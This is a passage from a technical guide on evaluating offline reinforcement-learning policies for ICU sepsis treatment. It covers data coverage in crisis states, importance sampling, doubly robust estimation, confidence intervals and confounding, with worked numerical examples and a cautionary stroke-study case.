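A treatment can be missing from the records because doctors never give it in that state, perhaps for good reason, or because they give it too rarely for the sample to include an example. More data helps only with the second problem, and we can't tell which applies from a count of zero. If doctors gave a treatment to 5% of such patients, a sample of 60 would contain no examples about one time in 20.

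Positivity is also very easy to satisfy, since a probability of one in a million is enough. A more useful measure is the estimated probability that doctors would give the recommended treatment, reported for critical states alone. If that probability is 0.6 for the 5,940 ordinary patients and 0.1 for the 60 in crisis, the overall average is 0.595, which obscures the low probability for patients in crisis.

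Some published measures of agreement capture how likely the policy is to choose the clinicians' treatments, rather than how often clinicians gave the treatments the policy would choose. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy agrees with clinicians, the probability the policy gives to the clinician's treatment, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose clinicians always give a moderate dose in some state, and the policy gives that dose with probability 0.6 and no drug with probability 0.4. The policy gives the clinicians' treatment a fairly high probability, but the records contain no outcomes for patients in that state who received no drug.

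The KL divergence has the same ambiguity. Measured from the doctors to the policy, it is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5. Measured from the policy to the doctors, it is infinite, because the policy uses a treatment that doctors never gave. Only the second measurement shows that the records lack this treatment, so a report should state the direction. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* interprets a low probability for the clinician's treatment as a sign that the clinician chose badly according to the policy. It could equally mean that the policy has moved away from the evidence in the records.

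Even a treatment that appears in the records may have been given for a reason that makes it useless as evidence. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* notes that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because the patient has moved to comfort care, and that the records don't label these cases. In the studies it cites, the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. A policy that lowers the vasopressor in severe shock might therefore appear to have many precedents, most of them in patients receiving comfort care. When only six patients match, clinicians can read all six patients' notes to check for this.

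Even policies built to resemble clinicians can select doses that the records don't cover. Pei and colleagues draw their policy's candidate doses from a model trained to imitate doctors, but they warn that this does not guarantee recorded examples of every dose the policy selects. An imitation model gives every dose some probability, including doses that no doctor chose for patients in that state.

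### Courses of treatment

A crisis usually takes more than one decision to resolve. If doctors give the recommended dose 10% of the time at each of three decisions, and their choices are independent, the expected number of crisis patients who match throughout is 60 × 0.1³ = 0.06. The loss is much slower when doctors and policy agree more often:

| Chance of a match at each decision | Patients after one decision | After two | After three |
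|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 48 | 38.4 | 30.7 |

With 0.06 expected matches, only about one test set in 17 would contain a matching patient, and that patient would have an importance weight of 1,000. To expect ten matches, the analyst would need 10,000 crisis patients, drawn from a million patients with sepsis. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues were left with 25 usable patients after this kind of attrition over whole stays.

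Doctors' choices are seldom independent, however, because a doctor who starts a high dose often continues it. If 10% of patients receive the dose at the first decision and 70% of those keep it at each of the next two, about three patients match the policy at all three decisions, compared with 0.06 if the choices were independent. The analyst should therefore multiply the probabilities and also count the actual matches after one, two and three decisions. If the results differ greatly, the model of the doctors' behaviour probably omits an important variable, such as the previous dose.

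Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need a patient who followed the policy throughout, but it does need every pairing of state and treatment that the policy would produce to be reasonably common in the records. Theorists measure this with *concentrability*:

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d_e(s,a)}{d_b(s,a)}$$

Here $d_e(s,a)$ is the share of all decisions in which a patient would be in state $s$ and receive treatment $a$ under the policy, and $d_b(s,a)$ is the same share under the clinicians. Suppose a MAP below 55 accounts for 3% of decisions under the clinicians but 6% under the policy, because the policy undertreats patients earlier in their stays. In this state, the policy gives the highest vasopressor level with probability 0.9 and the clinicians with probability 0.1. The ratio $d_e/d_b$ is then (0.06 × 0.9) / (0.03 × 0.1) = 18. Comparing only the treatment probabilities would give a ratio of 9, because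 it would miss that the state is twice as common under the policy.

Concentrability limits how much a regression's errors can grow. If the mean squared error is $E$ over the recorded decisions, it is at most $C\times E$ over the decisions the policy would face. With $C = 18$, a typical error of 5 points on the scale from −100 to +100 could grow to 5 × √18, or about 21 points. If the records contain no example of a pairing that the policy would produce, the ratio is infinite and there is no limit on the error.

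The maximum matters because the average ratio over the recorded decisions is 1 for any policy whose pairings all have some chance of occurring under the clinicians. Nobody has observed $d_e$, so an analyst must estimate it from a model of how patients respond, and that model is least reliable in the states where the ratio is likely to be large. A report of a finite concentrability should therefore include the counts behind it and name the model. The analyst needs no such model when a pairing is missing in a state that patients are already in on arrival, because the policy would certainly be applied there.

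### Effective sample size

For importance sampling, the usual summary of coverage is the effective sample size, which analysts calculate with a formula named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all $n$ weights are equal, the result is $n$. If one patient has all the weight, it is 1. For example, 12 patients might have these weights:

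| Patients | Weights | Sum | Sum of squares | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight without a crisis | 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.28 | 7.7 |
| Four with a crisis | 0, 0, 0.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.62 | 1.1 |
| All 12 | | 10.0 | 11.90 | 8.4 |

All the evidence about crises comes from one patient, even though the effective sample size of 8.4 out of 12 looks adequate. By comparison, estimating a death rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 96 equally weighted patients.

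The effective sample size can also rise when the sample becomes less informative. If the crisis patient with a weight of 1.9 had received a different treatment and had a weight of 0.1, the group's effective sample size would rise from 1.1 to 2.0, even though the group would have lost its one patient treated much as the policy advises. The sum of the weights would reveal this loss, because it would fall from 2.0 to 0.2. If the analyst starts multiplying the ratios at the first critical decision, the weights within the crisis group should average about 1, so four patients should have a total near 4. A total far below that suggests that the sample has missed the patients who matter most. If every weight is zero, the formula is undefined, and the analyst should report an effective sample size of zero.

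A high effective sample size does not mean the weights are right. If a team evaluates its own model of the doctors' behaviour as the new policy, every ratio is exactly 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of patients, however poor the model is.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

The measures so far require the analyst to name the critical states in advance. Density and distance methods search automatically for unfamiliar states, including combinations that no expert thought to list.

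A density method estimates how common states like the present one are. In its simplest form, each recorded patient adds a small bump centred on that patient's state, and the density at a new state is the sum of the bumps there. The analyst flags states where the sum is low. Where data are plentiful, thousands of bumps overlap and the estimate is stable. At a MAP of 43 with very high lactate, the estimate may depend on one or two patients and on the width the analyst chose for the bumps, so the method can't distinguish a rare state from an impossible one.

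Distance methods flag a state if, for example, its tenth-nearest recorded patient is far away. They share the weakness of clustering, since a fall in MAP from 72 to 45 barely changes a distance calculated from 48 variables. If the distance uses only three variables that clinicians chose for the scenario, such as MAP, lactate and current vasopressor dose, the same fall raises the typical distance between two patients from about 2.4 to 3.3 standard deviations, which is much easier to detect.

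The records may include many patients in a similar state but none who received the recommended treatment, so the analyst should search only among patients who received it. In the invented test set, only six crisis patients received the recommended dose at the first critical decision, so the tenth-nearest patient with that treatment can't be a crisis patient.

Analysts often set the threshold so that the method flags the most unusual 5% of the recorded states. The method then flags about 5% of similar new data, however good or poor the coverage is. Crises that make up 1% of the data may fall entirely inside or outside that flagged portion, so the share of critical states flagged is more informative than the overall share.

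Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, proposes a comparison that clinicians can inspect. A model selects a small set of real cases that typify current practice, and the analyst uses them to show in which situations a new policy differs from that practice. These cases are easier to discuss with an intensive-care doctor than a probability density. But a small set of typical cases may contain no crisis, so a validator should add cases from each hazard scenario by hand.

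### Errors in the estimated behaviour policy

Most of these measures rely on an estimate of how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. The estimate is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often doctors chose the treatment. For example, doctors should have chosen a treatment about 10% of the time when its estimated probability was 10%. The analyst can check this on patients left out of model fitting by grouping decisions by estimated probability and comparing each group's average estimate with how often doctors chose the treatment.

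Good overall calibration can hide a large error in critical states. Suppose a model predicts a 2% chance that doctors will use the highest vasopressor level in each of 10,000 routine decisions and a 10% chance in each of 60 critical ones, for a total of 206 expected uses. Doctors actually used it 200 times in routine decisions and 24 times in critical ones. Chance could easily explain the overall gap of 18 uses, but not the gap in critical decisions, where the model predicted only six. When evaluating a policy that always gives this dose, each critical decision in which the doctor also gave it multiplies the patient's weight by 10 instead of the correct 2.5. After three such decisions, the weight is 1,000 instead of about 16.

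Even a sound estimate is imprecise when it rests on few patients. If six of 60 received the dose, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 20%. A patient who matches at three such decisions would have a weight of 8,000 if the rate were 5% and 125 if it were 20%. The weights are therefore least certain for the patients with the largest weights.

Checking *covariate balance* tests whether weighting gives the treated and untreated groups the same mix of recorded characteristics. For example, suppose 80 of 100 patients with low blood pressure received a high dose, as did 20 of 100 with normal pressure. Low pressure is then four times as common among the treated patients as among the untreated. If each patient is weighted by one over the probability of the treatment she received, the 80 treated patients with low pressure count for 80 / 0.8 = 100, and the 20 with normal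 pressure for 20 / 0.2 = 100. The untreated patients also come out at 100 and 100, so the groups are balanced. If the model had wrongly estimated every probability as 0.5, low pressure would still be four times as common in the treated group, which would expose the error. The check can also reveal that the model left out a recorded variable, but not that doctors acted on something nobody recorded.

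Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this test to sepsis records prepared the same way as the AI Clinician's, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps. They compared patients who had received different sequences of treatments. On held-out data, weighting improved the balance of the typical variable only for the first two steps, or eight hours, while the median stay lasted 13 steps. When they considered fluid alone, with five dose levels, the improvement lasted four steps.

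These limits both correspond to 625 possible courses of treatment, since two decisions among 25 treatments allow 25² courses and four decisions among five treatments allow 5⁴. Beyond that, there may be too few patients on each course to compare. The match isn't conclusive, because the model also predicted doctors' choices better when it had only fluid to consider. Prediction was generally weak. With default settings, the model for all 25 treatments scored 0.94 out of 1 on its training data but 0.47 on held-out patients, and tuning raised the held-out score only to 0.48.

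Spear and colleagues also tried two common ways of controlling large weights, capping them and dividing them by their sum. They traced the apparent improvement in balance throughout the stay to an artefact. Late in a stay, almost every weight hits the cap, so all patients count equally again, as in the unweighted comparison. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect once each course has hardly any patients left. Good balance with capped weights may therefore mean only that the weights no longer adjust the comparison.

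The team judged balance partly by a conventional limit of 0.25, which is too strict here. That limit is meant for differences measured in standard deviations, but the team divided by the standard error. On that scale, chance produces an average difference of about 0.8 in a large sample even with perfect balance. The team acknowledges that the limit may not carry over. The comparison of weighted with unweighted balance is better evidence, though the team leaves open whether the weights are biased or the test is too noisy over long stays. Either way, nobody has shown that such weights make sepsis patients comparable beyond the first few decisions.

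The study reports results by time step and not for crises, where the test would be even weaker. With six treated patients and 54 untreated ones, a variable with no true imbalance would still differ between the groups by more than 0.25 standard deviations over half the time, by chance.

### Coverage by decision and by patient group

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (Simha, Ortholand and colleagues, 2026) examines a different decision, when a patient should leave intensive care, and shows how much an overall figure can leave out. It uses 82,480 admissions from MIMIC-IV to evaluate rules that either keep or discharge the patient every 12 hours. For each decision, the *match count* is the number of patients whose treatment had followed the rule up to and including that decision. The *coverage rate* is the match count divided by the number of patients whose earlier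 treatment was compatible with the rule.

One rule discharges patients only when 15 measurements, including blood pressure and heart rate, are all within set limits. Another discharges them unless they have a red flag such as a MAP below 50 or a lactate above 6. Both had match counts above 10,000 and coverage rates of about 0.6, but these figures included thousands of patients whom both the rule and the doctors kept, which hid gaps in coverage of discharges. When the team counted discharges separately, none matched under the stricter rule. Under the other, 3,476 matched in the first 12 hours and fewer than ten at each later time.

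The records contain no discharge of the kind the stricter rule requires, but the team's outcome model still estimated 90-day mortality under that rule at 86.0%, compared with 19.1% under current care. The 95% interval was only six points wide, from 83.4% to 89.4%. For the rule based on red flags, the model estimated a statistically significant fall in mortality of 1.2 points. Simha and colleagues consider the model's estimates for long stays too extreme and ask for more clinical investigation before anyone acts on the results. Confidence intervals reflect the scatter in the data under the model's assumptions, so they can't show that the model has filled a gap in the records by extrapolation.

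A sepsis policy that agrees with doctors when the patient is stable and departs from them in a crisis would produce the same pattern. The team's method of splitting the figures by recommended action also works here, and the figures can be split further by hazard scenario. The team also divided the effective sample size of the matching patients at each time by the number of those patients, and treated values below 0.3 as a warning. This ratio measures only how even the weights are. Three matching patients with equal weights would give the maximum value of 1, so the number of matches has to be reported beside it.

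Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSDT*, do report coverage by patient group. Their policy recommends fluid and vasopressor doses from a patient's measurements and from short descriptions of her condition. Fixed rules produce the descriptions, and a language model converts them into numbers that the policy can use. These are their figures for MIMIC-III:

| Severity at the start | Number | Agreement with doctors | Labelled out of distribution | KL divergence |
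|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,362 | 45.8% | 4.87% | 0.662 |
| Middle | 18,646 | 48.3% | 4.93% | 0.712 |
| Low | 1,914 | 39.9% | 5.17% | 0.883 |
| All | 28,922 | 47.0% | 4.84% | 0.685 |

The numbers are apparently counts of decisions, since the test set had only 2,786 stays. Patients are grouped by their first SAPS-II score, a general measure of illness severity, and stay in the same group afterward. The low group can therefore include patients who later collapse, and the high group can include many hours when patients are stable. The boundaries also differ between databases. In MIMIC-III the low group is below 75 and the high group starts at 85, while in MIMIC-IV the high group starts at 57, so a patient with a score of 60 would be in the low group in MIMIC-III and the high group in MIMIC-IV.

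Wu, Zhu and colleagues take the small out-of-distribution shares as a sign that the policy stays close to recorded practice, but they never define "out-of-distribution". The overall share of 4.84% is also lower than the share in every group, although a pooled percentage must lie between the lowest and highest group percentages. The group shares would combine to 4.93%, so either the calculation differs between rows or one of the figures is wrong. A threshold set to flag 5% of the data would also produce shares this close to 5% in every group.

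The paper's other evidence is that the policy's doses are about as spread out as the doctors', with a dispersion of 0.937 against 0.938. This can't establish coverage either, because shuffling the doses at random among the patients would leave the spread unchanged. The agreement figures are easier to interpret. They show that the policy's preferred treatment differs from the doctors' in more than half of decisions, and most often in the smallest group.

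None of these three studies reports coverage for critical states separately. Spear and colleagues divide their results by time, Simha and colleagues by time and decision, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues by severity at the start. Each could have added a row for patients with a MAP below 55, since all three had blood pressure in their data.

### A coverage report for each hazard scenario

A reviewer can ask for the figures below for each hazard scenario, including any that are zero. The developers should recalculate these figures, like the hazard counts, whenever they retrain the policy. The middle column shows possible values for the invented test set.

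| Figure to report | Invented crisis group | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct patients and decisions, for training and test records | 60 patients and 300 decisions in the test set | Repeated decisions from one patient add little evidence |
| Share of decisions from the three largest contributors | 40% | A few long crises can dominate |
| Patients who received the recommended treatment at the first critical decision | 6 of 60 | A zero means that any estimate is extrapolation |
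| Clinicians' reading of why those patients received it | Notes of all 6 reviewed | Comfort care or an unusual diagnosis can make a match irrelevant |
| Estimated probability of the recommended treatment, as a median and lowest tenth | 0.10 and 0.04 | An average over all patients hides low values |
| Predicted and actual uses of that treatment, in patients the behaviour model has not seen | 6.3 and 6 | Errors here multiply at every step |
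| Patients who still match after one, two and three decisions | 6, 1 and 0 | Few crises end after one decision |
| Effective sample size and total weight, counted from the first critical decision | Both 0 after three decisions | Importance sampling has nothing to work with |
| Largest ratio of state-treatment frequencies, with the counts and model behind it | 18, from a fitted patient model | Regression errors can grow with this ratio |
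| Patients with the same treatment within a stated distance, on named variables | 6 | A familiar state may lack the recommended treatment |
| Balance within the group before and after weighting, without capped weights | Too few patients to judge | Weights may fail to make patients comparable |

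## Estimating outcomes in critical states and their uncertainty

A coverage report shows how much evidence the records hold about a crisis. The next step is to estimate how many patients in crisis would survive under the policy. Most published methods instead estimate the average outcome for everyone admitted. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) point out in *PERRY* that researchers have largely neglected estimating a policy's value from a particular starting state, and that data from any one such state are sparse.

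### Starting the estimate at the crisis

The analyst begins each patient's record at the first decision where she meets the written definition of the critical state. If $t_c$ is that step, the quantity to estimate is

$$V_c=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=t_c}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-t_c}\,r_t\right],$$

the expected return among patients who enter the state, if clinicians treat them until $t_c$ and the policy treats them from then on. Each patient counts once, even if she dies before the next decision. If the definition requires a MAP below 55 for five minutes, the record should start when the five minutes end. An earlier start would count treatments from those minutes but leave out anyone who died or recovered during them.

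This value applies to a policy that takes over from clinicians during a crisis. Like the hazard counts, it leaves out crises that the policy would cause or prevent if it were used from admission.

Starting late, at the crisis, makes importance sampling easier because the weight is a product over only the crisis decisions. The analyst can shorten the product further by estimating what would happen if the policy chose only the first dose and clinicians then resumed control. In the previous section's invented group of 60 crisis patients, six received the recommended highest vasopressor level at the first decision, but none received it at all three decisions, so the example below estimates the effect of the first dose alone.

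### Three estimates from the same 60 patients

Suppose that 30 of the 60 patients survived, including four of the six who received the highest dose. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, with no discounting. Doctors gave that dose with probability 0.1 for every patient, so each of the six has a weight of 10 and each of the other 54 has a weight of zero.

Weighted importance sampling gives the average return of the six, (400 − 200) / 6 = 33, which corresponds to 67% survival.

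For fitted Q-evaluation, the analyst fits a regression to the training patients and applies it to the 60. Suppose it predicts an average return of 40, equivalent to 70% survival, if all 60 receive the highest level. This estimate depends on the patients' condition when their crisis began, but not on whether any of them lived.

Doubly robust estimation starts from the regression's prediction and corrects it with the outcomes of matching patients. Statisticians developed it for single decisions, and Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to sequences. The analyst works backwards from the last step of each patient's record:

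$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left[r_t+\gamma\,\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio at step $t$, $\hat Q$ is the regression's prediction for a state and treatment, $\hat V(s_t)$ is that prediction averaged over the treatments the policy would give, and $\hat V^{\text{DR}}$ is zero after the last step. The estimate is the average of $\hat V^{\text{DR}}$ at the start of the crisis.

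Suppose the six patients were sicker than the rest, and the regression predicted an average return of 20 for them. Their real average was 33, so they did 13 points better than predicted. The doubly robust estimate adds those 13 points to the prediction of 40 for the whole group, which gives 53, or 77% survival.

If one more of the six had died, two of the estimates would have fallen sharply:

| Method | Estimated survival | With one more death | Main assumption | Failure with few patients |
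|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 67% | 50% | The behaviour probabilities are right | One or two patients decide the result |
| Doubly robust | 77% | 60% | Either those probabilities or the regression is right | Large weights multiply the regression's errors |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 70% | 70% | The regression can represent the true returns, and the records cover them | The estimate is steady even when it is wrong |

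All three also assume that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices.

The second method is called "doubly robust" because its bias vanishes as the data grow if either the behaviour model or the regression is correct. A crisis group has little data, which is likely to make both models inaccurate. Jiang and Li also require the analyst to fit the regression and the policy on patients not used for the correction.

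They also proved that a good regression removes only the noise from the doctors' choices, not the noise from the disease. If each of the 60 patients has an even chance of survival, the standard error with a perfect regression is √(10 × 100² / 60), or 41 points. This equals 20 percentage points of survival, the same as the standard error of a plain average over six patients.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this noise by relying on the regression, so the analyst needs to test the regression in the critical state. One way is to evaluate the clinicians' own policy, for which the outcomes are known. Every importance ratio is then 1, so the doubly robust estimate should be close to the patients' actual return. In Pei and colleagues' study of a language-model policy, the doubly robust estimate for the clinicians was 0.667 on a scale from −1 to +1, while fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.567. This difference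 of 0.100 is nearly as large as the 0.118 by which the new policy's fitted Q-evaluation estimate exceeded the clinicians'. An analyst can run the same check on crisis patients alone, where the error may well be larger.

Importance sampling has a further trap when the policy is deterministic. To avoid weights of zero, Sun and Tang mix the policy with the clinicians' estimated habits:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=a^*\}+\varepsilon\,\hat\pi_b(a\mid s),$$

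where $a^*$ is the policy's choice. If ε is 0.1, a match in the invented crisis multiplies a patient's weight by 0.9 / 0.1 + 0.1 = 9.1, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. Over three decisions, one patient matched twice and five matched once. The first has a weight of 8.3, and the other 59 together have about 0.5. Weighted importance sampling would then report, in effect, whether that one patient lived, although her doctors departed from the policy at the third decision. A full match would have had a weight of about 750.

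### Confidence intervals

An interval that holds under almost any circumstances is usually too wide to use. Jiang and Li give Hoeffding's inequality as an example. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ independent results that span a range $b$ lies within

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. For 60 patients whom the policy had really treated, $b$ is 200 and the 95% margin is 35 points either way. With weights of up to 10, the weighted returns span 2,000 points and the margin grows to 351, more than the entire scale. Analysts therefore use approximations, which work well in large samples and poorly in small ones.

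The most common approximation is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 60 patients at random from the 60, with replacement, keeping each patient's decisions together. She recalculates the estimate, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. Ideally she also refits the behaviour model and the regression each time, because both depend on which patients are in the sample.

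Bootstrap intervals can be far too narrow in a crisis group. Pei and colleagues reported a doubly robust value of 0.881 for their policy, with an interval from 0.762 to 0.968, although the effective sample size after weighting was only 1.9 patients. They acknowledge that they did not refit the models for each resample. They also resampled survivors and non-survivors separately, so every resample contained the same number of deaths and the interval left out the chance variation in mortality. Their interval for fitted Q-evaluation of random dosing was even narrower, from 0.379 to 0.411. That estimate does not use the test patients' outcomes, so its interval reflects only variation in the patients' starting states.

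Mandyam and colleagues construct an interval for a policy's value from a given starting state. A generative model simulates patients under the policy, and the analyst compares their returns with those of real patients who started from the same state. After reweighting the real patients to account for the change of policy, the analyst finds a range that should contain, say, 95% of the differences and adds it to the average simulated return. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set an interval's width without assuming a particular distribution. In tests that included a sepsis simulator, the intervals contained the true values.

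With a survival-only reward, though, the band would be too wide to be useful for patients in critical states. If half the patients die, a real patient and a simulated one have opposite outcomes half the time, and their rewards then differ by 200 points. A 95% band would have to run from −200 to +200. The approach suits outcomes that vary by degree, such as hours of low blood pressure.

### When no patient dies

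If all six matching patients had survived, every bootstrap resample that included any of them would show 100% survival, and the interval would have no width. The *rule of three* gives a more honest answer. If a harm occurs with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no deaths among 60 patients, the death rate could still be about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 patients without a death. These figures use the approximation 3/n, which is too high for very small groups, so the exact formula is better there. For six patients, the exact formula gives 39%, while 3/n gives 50%.

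The rule also applies to other harms, such as a cardiac arrest within an hour of a dose change, and to counts of hazardous recommendations. A policy that made no hazardous recommendation in 60 distinct patients may still make one in 5% of such patients. The rule assumes that patients are independent and equally weighted. For weighted data, an analyst can substitute the effective sample size as a rough guide, but with 1.9 effective patients the exact formula gives an upper limit of 79% for the death rate even if nobody died.

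### Averaging the worst outcomes

Some researchers replace the average return with a measure that concentrates on bad results. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst share α of returns:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Z(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $Z(\tau)$ is the return that a share $\tau$ of cases fall below. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much an average can conceal. In their simulation, a car had to reach a goal, and driving too fast brought an occasional large penalty. Two policies that accelerated as hard as possible had an average return of 79.8, but the worst tenth of their trips averaged only about 16. A cautious policy averaged 48.0 both overall and in its worst tenth. It took 33 steps to arrive instead of 24 and never entered the risky range of speeds. One of the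 two fast policies came from a method that was itself meant to limit risk but assumed that returns follow a bell curve, so a policy's risk-averse training is no substitute for checking its tail.

The measure is much less useful for sepsis policies whose reward depends only on survival. If 20% of patients die, the worst 5% of returns are all −100, and they stay at −100 under any policy that doesn't cut mortality below 5%. Raising the level $\alpha$ above the mortality rate $m$ doesn't help either, because the CVaR is then $100(1 - 2m/\alpha)$, which depends only on overall mortality. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the policy raised mortality in a crisis from 50% to 80% but lowered it overall. At a level of 25%, the policy's CVaR is −57 and the clinicians' is −62, so the policy still looks better.

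Discounting separates the deaths by when they occur, which is unhelpful. With γ at 0.99, a death two steps into the record has a return of −98, and a death after 18 steps has a return of −83. The earliest deaths therefore have the worst returns, and a policy can improve its score by postponing deaths.

CVaR becomes informative when the outcome varies in severity. Two policies might have the same death rate in a crisis, while the worst-affected tenth of patients spend 30 minutes with a MAP below 55 mmHg under one policy and three hours under the other. The analyst still has to estimate those outcomes from matching patients, and if there are only six, the worst-affected tenth amounts to less than one patient.

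Bad predicted outcomes can also have two sources. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, distinguish between risk from chance events and risk from a lack of data, which they measure by the disagreement among several fitted models. Their method trains a policy to avoid both together, but validation should assess them separately, because more records would reduce the disagreement without making the disease less dangerous.

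### An apparent gain in 44,894 stroke patients

Rhee's stroke study is the best-documented case of a favourable estimate that failed. The study did not concern crises, but its estimate failed even with a sample nine times the size of the one behind Pei and colleagues' policy. The patients came from 20 hospitals, and the policy chose among six drug combinations soon after the stroke and again at discharge. The reward depended mainly on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

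The small gain mentioned earlier was 0.0069 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. Despite the low p-value, the gain was small. One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 in these units, so 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point.

Importance sampling could not confirm the original gain. After only two decisions, the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. A weight that large requires the behaviour model to have given that patient's two recorded treatments a geometric mean probability below one in 30 million, which suggests that the model's estimates for her were badly wrong. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, eight times the original gain.

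Rhee traced the gain to the reward. A patient's score after three months depends heavily on how severe her stroke was, and a model that used only facts known before treatment predicted 70% of the variation. If the model predicts a score of 4 for one patient, who scores 4, and a score of 1 for another, who scores 2, the second patient has the higher raw reward even though she did worse than predicted. Since doctors also choose treatments according to severity, a good prognosis can look like the effect of a drug in the evaluation.

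The correction was to reward each patient for the difference between her actual and predicted scores. These are the estimated gains over the doctors:

| Reward | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Score at three months | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |
| Score at one year, 35,744 patients | +0.0133 (p = 0.001) | −0.0004 (p = 0.843) |

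The correction in the second row covered both the final score and the penalty. Correcting only the final score turned the gain into a loss of 0.0065.

In an exact calculation, the correction would not change the gain, because the policy and the doctors start with the same patients and subtracting the same prediction lowers both values equally. The collapse therefore suggests errors in the learning and evaluation methods more than a flaw in the outcome itself. The test is imperfect because the three-month correction also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and because a policy trained on the new reward can differ from the old one. The one-year comparison avoids the first problem, and its gain vanished completely.

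The correction could also have removed some real benefit, because severity and treatment are correlated. Rhee put the loss at no more than 27%, which would raise the corrected three-month gain only to about 0.0045. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in new strokes under any of the treatments compared. A sepsis team could apply the same correction with little extra work by predicting survival from the patient's condition at the start of the crisis, then repeating the evaluation with the difference between actual and predicted survival as the reward.

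### Many rewards and many subgroups

The study also illustrates the danger of multiple comparisons. Rhee tried 14 reward designs, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The first gain (p = 0.048) misses this threshold. The second passes easily, yet it still disappeared because the correction protects against chance findings but not bias.

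The policy also seemed to offer the most benefit at hospitals whose doctors agreed with it least (a correlation of −0.495, p = 0.027), but with the corrected reward the correlation shrank to −0.026. The estimated effect of statins was still several times larger in severe strokes than in mild ones after the correction, and Rhee treats this only as a reason to design a trial.

For a sepsis policy with four hazard scenarios, a claim of benefit in any one scenario would need a p-value below 0.0125. That threshold is too strict for harm, because a small crisis group will rarely produce a p-value that low even if the policy is dangerous. A lack of significance should therefore not count as evidence of safety. The lower end of the confidence interval for survival is more useful. If four of six patients survive, the exact 95% interval runs from 22% to 96%, so the survival rate under the policy could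 plausibly be as low as 22%, which would be disastrous.

### Causes that nobody recorded

Estimates from even a large group of patients in crisis can be misleading if doctors acted on information missing from the data. Suppose 1,000 patients have a crisis, and 200 of them have an unrecorded plan to limit treatment. Of those 200, 10% receive a high dose of vasopressor and 90% die. Of the other 800, half receive the high dose and 40% die. The dose has no effect on anyone's survival.

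| Treatment | Patients with the plan | Other patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose | 20 | 400 | 178 | 42% |
| Lower dose or none | 180 | 400 | 322 | 56% |

The high dose appears to prevent one death for every eight patients treated, but this estimate is wrong. None of the three estimation methods can detect the error, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

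Sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to account for a result. A popular summary is the E-value. If $RR$ is the ratio of the two death rates, with the larger on top, then

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

In the example, the ratio is 1.31 and the E-value is 1.9. A hidden cause could explain the whole difference if it were associated with both treatment and death by risk ratios of at least 1.9. The plan to limit treatment exceeds both thresholds, since it multiplies the risk of death by 2.25 and is more than six times as common among patients who did not receive the high dose. Clinicians can judge whether a hidden cause of the required strength is plausible, and in septic shock it usually is.

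A high E-value doesn't guarantee that a gain is real either. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.4 for the gain of 0.0101, which later vanished, and explains that the E-value covers hidden causes but not a reward that reflects the patient's prognosis. The number itself is also doubtful because no standard formula converts a difference in policy value into a risk ratio. Rhee used a formula based on the gain divided by its standard error. With the same evidence, counting the 15 overlapping model fits as 15 independent results instead of three raised the E-value from 18 to 302.

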